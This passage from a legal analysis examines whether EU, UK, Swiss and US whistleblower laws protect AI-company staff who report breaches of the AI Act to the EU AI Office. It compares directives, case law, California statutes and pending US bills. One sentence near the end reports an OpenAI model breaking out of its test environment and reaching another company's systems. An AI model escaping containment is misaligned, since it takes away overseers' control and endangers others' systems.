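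Article 8 lets her rely on Irish law because the parties chose it, and she can sue in Ireland because her employer is based there. If she is on the Irish payroll and in the Irish social insurance system, a court has good reason to find a sufficiently close link with Irish law. The company could still argue that the Irish statute doesn't protect people who habitually work abroad, just as the Belgian statute didn't protect the agent in Turkey. She should get an Irish lawyer's advice on this before reporting.

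Her case is much weaker if a Singapore subsidiary employs her and copied a clause choosing Irish law from the group's standard contract. She can no longer sue in Ireland under Article 21 of Brussels I bis, since neither her employer nor her workplace is there. If the contract instead chooses Singapore law, she has little basis for claiming Irish protection, even if her managers are in Dublin and she works on a model sold across Europe.

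### London, Zurich, Oslo and Reykjavik

Many of the European staff who know most about advanced models work outside the EU, so they may lack EU protection. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have opened offices in London and Zurich as well as in the EU cities mentioned earlier. The companies' office announcements rarely show how many people at each site work on unreleased models.

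**A researcher in London is normally not covered by the Directive.** Freshfields pointed out that the United Kingdom didn't have to implement it after leaving the EU. The UK has kept an amended version of *Regulation (EC) No 593/2008* (2008), or Rome I, so a British court still looks at where an employee habitually works, which for someone in London leads to the UK's own whistleblower law. Brussels I bis stopped applying in the UK on 31 December 2020, but *Peder Prähl & Ors v Sebastian Lapinski*, a British judgment published by The National Archives, describes a replacement rule that lets employees sue some foreign employers in the UK.

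**A researcher in Zurich isn't normally covered either.** Switzerland has signed the 2007 Lugano Convention with the EU, Denmark, Norway and Iceland, according to a recital in Brussels I bis. The convention determines which courts can hear a case and helps people enforce judgments across borders, but it doesn't extend EU whistleblower law to Switzerland. In 2020, the Swiss parliament rejected a bill to protect private-sector whistleblowers.

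Staff in London or Zurich can make the same argument as the researcher in Singapore if their employer is an EU company and their contract chooses an EU country's law. They may also be able to cite the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Kodama and Chen explain that companies that sign its safety chapter commit not to retaliate against people who give authorities information about systemic risks that they learned through work for the company. The commitment, as they quote it, has no geographical limit. But the company makes it under EU regulation, so an employee may not be able to enforce it in a British or Swiss court.

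Norway and Iceland are outside the EU but belong to the European Economic Area (EEA), which extends much of EU law to them. An EU act applies there only after a joint committee adds it to the EEA agreement. The Directive's title lacks the usual note "Text with EEA relevance". That note isn't decisive, but an employee in Oslo or Reykjavik should assume that the Directive does not apply unless she can find a decision adding it, and should check her own country's whistleblower law. The AI Act carries the note, so Norway and Iceland could adopt it without the Directive, which Article 87 of the Act relies on to protect whistleblowers.

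## Staff in the United States who report on models sold in the EU

Most people with inside knowledge of the leading AI models work in the United States. AIWI estimates that about 15,000 people there work at the frontier of AI, roughly 5,000 of them in research and engineering.

An example is a safety researcher in San Francisco who works for a Delaware company under a California contract. In September 2026 she finds that the company is selling a model in the EU without having done the evaluations that the AI Act requires for the most advanced models. She reports this to the AI Office through its whistleblower tool. The company works out who sent the report and dismisses her in October. The Directive would fully protect her if she worked in Dublin, but it probably gives her no protection in San Francisco, although there is a serious argument that it should.

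### The argument for EU protection

A company that sells its AI model in the EU is bound by the AI Act. Article 87 of the Act applies the Directive to reports of infringements, and it doesn't limit this to reports from people in the EU. An employee in the United States who reports her company also passes the Directive's four-question test, and none of the questions is about where she works.

The Directive's purpose also supports protecting staff in the United States, since recital 37 calls for broad protection to enforce EU law effectively. Recital 8, on product safety, describes businesses in the manufacturing and distribution chain as the primary source of evidence. For a model developed in California, most of that evidence is in California. If the Directive excludes staff there, the people responsible for testing the model are unprotected, even though those who sell it in Munich are covered.

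The Court of Justice has also applied EU market rules to conduct abroad. In *Zuchtvieh-Export* (C-424/13, 2015), a company wanted to send cattle by road from Kempten in Bavaria to Andijan in Uzbekistan. The authorities in Kempten refused to approve the journey because the plan for the stages outside the EU didn't follow EU animal welfare rules. The Court held that the plan had to comply with those rules for the whole journey.

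*European Federation for Cosmetic Ingredients* (C-592/14, 2016) concerned companies that had tested ingredients on animals outside the EU to sell cosmetics in China and Japan. The Court held that, regardless of where the tests took place, EU law could bar products with those ingredients from the EU market if the companies used the test results to prove that the products were safe to sell in the EU.

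The researcher can argue that if the EU can regulate how a company treats cattle in Kazakhstan, it can also forbid a company that sells models in France from dismissing people in California for informing the AI Office.

### Why the argument probably fails

The cattle rules led to a decision inside the EU on whether to approve a journey, and the cosmetics rules led to one on whether to allow a sale. Neither gave workers outside the EU a claim against employers outside the EU. The AI Act works in a similar way when the AI Office fines an American company or restricts its model.

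The Directive, by contrast, is addressed to the member states, so the researcher has to sue under a national statute. The company sells its model in all 27 member states, so it isn't clear which one's statute she would choose. Under Rome I, an EU court would normally start with the law of California, where she habitually works. She also has none of the ties to a member state that helped Boukhalfa, the embassy employee in Algiers.

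The lack of a territorial limit in Article 87 is weaker evidence than it seems that the article protects staff in the United States. When lawmakers wanted the AI Act to reach foreign companies, they said so in Article 2, which covers providers in third countries but covers people affected by AI only if they are located in the Union. Recital 37 of the Whistleblower Directive mentions third-country nationals, but that refers to citizenship, not place of work. Recital 69 of the Directive calls for people who report to EU bodies to have minimum standards of protection "throughout the Union", which suggests that lawmakers had people inside the Union in mind.

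She would also have trouble finding an EU court to hear her case. Brussels I bis gives EU courts no jurisdiction over an American company's dismissal of someone who works in San Francisco. If she were a French citizen, France's own rules might let her sue in France, but the judge would probably still apply California law to her dismissal.

An American court would have no reason to apply a directive addressed to European governments. It would apply California law, under which a company can usually dismiss an employee without giving a reason. An employee challenging her dismissal would have to identify a specific American rule that it broke.

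AIWI also concludes that a California employee gets no EU protection against retaliation, but it still sees reasons for her to use the tool, such as the AI Office's confidentiality rules, technical expertise and enforcement powers. Europeans report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for similar reasons. Unlike the AI Office, the SEC pays whistleblowers rewards, and AIWI says that 20 percent of them in 2021 went to people outside the United States.

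Ethisphere's *Implications of the EU Whistleblower Directive* takes a broader view of who is covered. Erica Salmon Byrne, an Ethisphere executive who specialises in corporate compliance, argues that the Directive covers any behaviour that affects EU residents. On that view, staff outside the EU who raise concerns about a multinational with EU operations are "arguably in-scope".

The Directive covers listed fields of EU law and people with a work connection to the organisation that broke that law. It contains no such rule about effects on residents. Byrne's view is sensible advice for a company deciding whose reports its global hotline should take, because treating everyone as protected has little downside. An employee who relies on that view takes a much greater risk. Koivula and Koch would protect people outside the EU who have an EU employment contract, but even they don't extend this to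 someone with a California contract.

### A comparison with the due diligence directive

Another EU law, Directive 2024/1760 on corporate sustainability due diligence, also applies the Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches, as Article 87 does. It will require very large companies to look for and address harm to people and the environment in their supply chains, including outside the EU.

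For example, a compliance officer in Munich might learn that a Malaysian factory making server parts for her company dumps chemicals in a river. Once the new duties apply, she could report that her company had ignored the problem, and German law would protect her even though the pollution is in Malaysia. The San Francisco researcher is in the opposite position, because her report concerns sales in the EU but she works in California.

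A worker at the Malaysian factory is in a position more like hers. Read literally, Article 4(1)(d) of the Whistleblower Directive covers him, because he works under the direction of a supplier. But then a European whistleblower law would govern his dismissal by a Malaysian employer, and it is hard to believe lawmakers intended this.

They gave people like him a separate complaints procedure. According to Huys (2024), in *Blowing the whistle on labour rights infringements*, anyone affected by the harm can use it, as can trade unions and some civil society organisations, and none of them needs a work connection to the company. Huys finds most of the protection similar on paper, but sees a serious weakness in the wording on retaliation, which seems to require companies only to keep the complainant's identity confidential. Once a company knows or guesses who complained, it might have no further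 duty to protect that person.

This supports the narrower reading of the Whistleblower Directive. If the directive already protected workers everywhere, lawmakers would have had less reason to create a weaker procedure for people abroad. The point isn't decisive, because the procedure also serves people who don't work for anyone in the supply chain, such as those who live beside the river.

The researcher can cite the AI Act itself, whereas, as Huys points out, people who report under the due diligence directive have to identify a breach of the national law that implements it. This makes the breach easier for her to describe, but it doesn't give her access to a court or a remedy.

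### When the company acts inside the EU

Her position improves if some of the retaliation happens in Europe. For example, she might have accepted a transfer to the company's Dublin subsidiary before she reported, and the subsidiary might withdraw the offer when it hears about her report. Irish law would have governed that job, and she can sue the subsidiary in Ireland because it is based there.

She has a reasonable claim for the loss of the Dublin job, but not the San Francisco one. The subsidiary could object that she learned of the breach in California, while working for another company, but the Irish statute covers information from a work-related context and doesn't require the wrongdoing to have happened in Ireland.

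Her claim is much weaker if a manager in Dublin only advises the American parent to dismiss her. An Irish court could hear a case against the subsidiary, but under Rome II it would probably apply California law, because she loses her salary there.

EU law can also protect people in Europe who help her. If an engineer at the Dublin subsidiary confidentially sends her sales records for the report and loses his job over it, he can claim protection as a facilitator under Irish law. The definition of a reporting person doesn't mention where that person works, so her lack of a remedy in California shouldn't defeat his claim in Ireland. If he has seen enough evidence to report the breach himself, it would be safer for him to send the report than for her.

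**Being sued in a European court** probably gives her the best chance of using the Directive herself. Suppose she moves to Lisbon after her dismissal and the company sues her there for breach of confidence. Under Article 21(7), people the Directive covers can ask a court to dismiss such a case if they had reasonable grounds to believe the report was necessary to reveal a breach.

The company would reply that California law governs her confidentiality agreement. But a Portuguese judge can refuse to apply foreign law if the result would violate Portugal's public policy or its overriding rules. Making someone pay damages for telling an EU regulator about a breach of EU law could well be such a result. Refusing would not mean regulating a job in California, because the judge would only be deciding what a Portuguese court will enforce.

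The company can avoid the problem by suing her in San Francisco. If it wins and wants to collect from her savings in Portugal, it has to ask a Portuguese court to recognise the American judgment, and she can then raise the public policy objection. That objection would not protect her savings in California.

### The reverse case: Liu v. Siemens

American law has a similar gap for people who work abroad. In *Liu v. Siemens AG* (2014), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit heard the case of Liu Meng-Lin, a Taiwanese compliance officer at the Chinese subsidiary of the German company Siemens. Liu believed that Siemens employees were making improper payments to officials in China and North Korea to sell medical equipment. He reported his suspicions internally, including to a senior executive in Shanghai. According to his complaint, Siemens then restricted his authority, demoted him and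 dismissed him. He reported to the SEC two months later.

Liu sued under the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial reform law that forbids employers to retaliate against certain whistleblowers. The court assumed that his account was true but dismissed the case, because American courts presume that a statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. Liu pointed out that the ban applies to every employer, since it begins with the words "no employer", but the court considered such general wording insufficient. Another section of the Act applies to some conduct abroad, and the court inferred that Congress had not meant the ban on retaliation to do so.

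Siemens had shares listed on the New York Stock Exchange, but the court found this connection too slight. Liu, his employer, the alleged corruption and the dismissal were all outside the United States.

The researcher's argument from the general wording of Article 87 resembles Liu's argument from "no employer". An EU court would not apply the American presumption and would probably give more weight to the Directive's purpose. Her facts are also stronger than Liu's, because the breach concerns sales in the EU and she reported it to an EU body before her dismissal. But she too was employed and dismissed abroad, and a ban on retaliation regulates employment and dismissal. An EU court could also follow the American court's reasoning about the different sections of the American statute, because the AI Act explicitly covers foreign providers but does not mention their staff.

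Both legal systems accept information from people they may not protect. Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus* (2026) notes that people who aren't US citizens can receive SEC awards. So a compliance officer in Shanghai might receive an SEC award but have no remedy under US law if his employer dismisses him for reporting.

### What else could protect the researcher

The researcher works in the United States, so she can use American laws that Liu could not use. The difficulty is that she reported to a European body about a European law. The table compares the EU's Code of Practice, three existing American protections and one bill.

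| | Who it covers | Who may receive the report | What the report must concern | Does a report only to the AI Office fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, Measure 8.3 | Anyone who learned the information through work for a signatory | Competent authorities | Systemic risks from the signatory's models | Yes, but she may not be able to enforce it |
| California Labor Code section 1107.1 (SB 53) | Employees responsible for managing the risk of serious safety incidents | California's Attorney General, a federal authority, a supervisor or a covered colleague with power to investigate | A danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53's transparency rules | No |
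| California Labor Code section 1102.5 | All employees | A government or law enforcement agency, a supervisor, a colleague with power to investigate, or a public body holding an inquiry | A violation of federal, state or local law | Only if it also reveals an American violation, and even then it is uncertain |
| SEC programme | People who report securities violations | The SEC | Violations of securities law, such as misleading shareholders | No |
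| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Employees and independent contractors | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress or supervisors | Violations of federal law, specific dangers or security failures involving AI | Uncertain |

The Code of Practice comes closest to addressing the situation of US staff who report on models sold in the EU. Kodama and Chen list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the companies that have signed its safety chapter. These companies commit not to retaliate through dismissal, demotion, legal action, negative evaluations or a hostile work environment. The commitment covers only systemic risks, so a report about missing evaluations would probably qualify, but one about a false summary of training data would not.

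If the company broke this promise by dismissing her, she could tell the AI Office, which might treat the dismissal as a sign that the company isn't following the Code. That could lead to closer scrutiny or a fine, but not to compensation for her. She might have a claim in California if the company repeated the promise in its staff policy, which signatories have to send to their workers every year. She could argue that the policy had become part of her employment terms, but the company would point to the usual clause saying that such policies aren't contracts.

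**SB 53**, California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, covers her as an employee because she tests models for dangerous abilities. It doesn't cover her report to the AI Office, because the office is neither California's Attorney General nor, in any ordinary sense, a "federal authority", and a breach of the AI Act is not in itself a breach of SB 53.

But the same conduct may break both laws. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. If her company committed in its framework to the evaluations it skipped, she can report a breach of Californian law to the Attorney General. She could also report a danger to public safety without naming any breach, but only if it comes from a "catastrophic" risk. According to Sayidali and colleagues, that means more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

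**Section 1102.5** is an older California law that protects employees in every industry. It refers to "a government or law enforcement agency" without specifying an American one, so an employee who reports to the AI Office can argue that it qualifies. But the information must reveal a violation of a federal, state or local rule, and a breach of the AI Act alone is not one. If her report also shows that the company broke SB 53, she has an argument under section 1102.5, though a court might still decide that the legislature meant only American agencies.

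The section also forbids an employer from retaliating because it believes an employee "may disclose" information. If the company dismissed her because it feared she would go to the Attorney General next, she could have a claim even though she had written only to the AI Office. An internal message in which a manager worries about this would be valuable evidence.

She would be much safer sending the facts to the Attorney General before she writes to the AI Office, or on the same day, and naming the California rule she thinks the company broke. The company might then say that it dismissed her for the unprotected report to the AI Office. But under California law she only has to show that the protected report contributed to her dismissal. That is more than she would have to prove at the start under the Directive, but the company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would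 have dismissed her anyway.

Confidentiality agreements are a separate problem for US staff who report to the EU's AI Office. California's SB 53 overrides agreements that stop covered employees from reporting to the recipients it names, but the AI Office isn't one of them. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity for disclosing trade secrets in confidence to federal, state or local officials, or to a lawyer, to report a suspected violation of law, but not for disclosing them to EU officials.

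She should therefore speak to a lawyer before sending the AI Office any documents. She might be able to describe the missing evaluations in general terms and leave the AI Office to demand the records from the company. That lowers the risk of a trade secrets claim, but her description could still breach the agreement.

AIWI suggests that American staff may qualify for the SEC programme if their information shows that the company materially misled shareholders. A listed AI developer might have done this if it told investors that its models complied with the AI Act while its managers knew that nobody had run the evaluations. Staff would struggle to connect their report with securities law if the company said nothing to investors about compliance, or if the missing tests would not have affected investors' decisions.

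The US Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that Dodd-Frank's ban on retaliation protects only people who have reported to the SEC. A report to the AI Office doesn't count as a report to the SEC, although AIWI notes that it doesn't automatically forfeit SEC protection. An employee who goes to the SEC only after her dismissal, as Liu did, is too late for this protection.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

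Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Sayidali and colleagues, writing in August when the amendment was still a proposal, considered it the best chance for these protections to reach a vote. They add that a broader bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, includes its own whistleblower protections.

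According to Cleary Gottlieb, Grassley's bill would protect reports of violations of federal law, of failures to respond to a "substantial and specific danger", and of security weaknesses that could let someone acquire emerging AI technology. The danger category could help the San Francisco researcher because it doesn't require a breach of American law. A report of missing paperwork would not qualify, but a report that the company sold a model without checking whether it helps people make biological weapons might.

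Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the gap with an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An employee who had warned a government body of this danger beforehand might have had no clear protection, because there might have been no violation of law to report. They note that most state whistleblower laws also protect only reports of legal violations, though New York's is an exception.

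It is less clear whether the bill would cover a report to the AI Office. Congress Docket, a website that summarises bills, lists the recipients as regulatory officials, the Attorney General, law enforcement or regulatory agencies, Congress and supervisors. The AI Office is a regulatory agency in the everyday sense, but an American court would probably assume that Congress meant American ones. The researcher would do better to send her warning to a federal agency too. If the company retaliated, she would first complain to the Department of Labor, and the bill provides a further route if the department takes more than 180 days to decide.

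Three broader proposals on advanced AI were also before Congress in early December 2026. None of them would override stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), so California could keep its own protections if one passed.

### Ways to close the gap

The simplest change would be for California or Congress to add the AI Office to the recipients covered by their whistleblower laws. They would also have to protect reports about the AI Act, or at least about dangers that don't break American law. The main obstacle is that lawmakers may not want to help employees take an American company's secrets to a foreign regulator. Lawmakers would also need to name the regulators they trust, since a law that covered every foreign agency would protect reports to the Chinese government.

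The AI Office could instead offer to pass her report to California's Attorney General. According to AIWI, the Office needs a whistleblower's consent before it shares identifying information with third parties, so she could decide whether to be named. But SB 53 protects employees who disclose information to the Attorney General, and a court might not count a report forwarded by the AI Office as her own disclosure. She can avoid that doubt by sending the report to the Attorney General herself.

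The EU could also make non-retaliation a condition of selling AI models there, much as it bans the sale of cosmetics tested on animals. The AI Office could then fine a company that dismissed an employee in San Francisco for contacting it, without help from an American court. But it would have to establish why the company dismissed her, and most of the witnesses and documents would be in California. The AI Office is a technology regulator and has little experience of employment disputes. A fine would also not replace her salary, though the law could let the AI Office order compensation as well.

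A more ambitious reform would extend the Directive itself to people outside the EU, which the Commission could consider in its current evaluation. But the Directive also covers food, transport and ordinary products, so a general rule would give European remedies to factory workers worldwide. A rule for AI alone would be easier to manage. A court in Dublin could then award the researcher compensation, and she could try to collect it from the parent company's assets in Europe, but she would still need an American court to get her job back.

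The most practical option may be to strengthen the Code of Practice. During the drafting, AIWI pushed for extensive and reliable commitments against retaliation. A revised Code could require signatories to put a promise not to retaliate into the employment contracts of all their staff, wherever they work. The researcher could then sue for breach of contract in California, and the judge would not have to apply EU law to her dismissal. But the Code is voluntary. Meta declined to sign the current version, and other companies might refuse to sign a stricter one.
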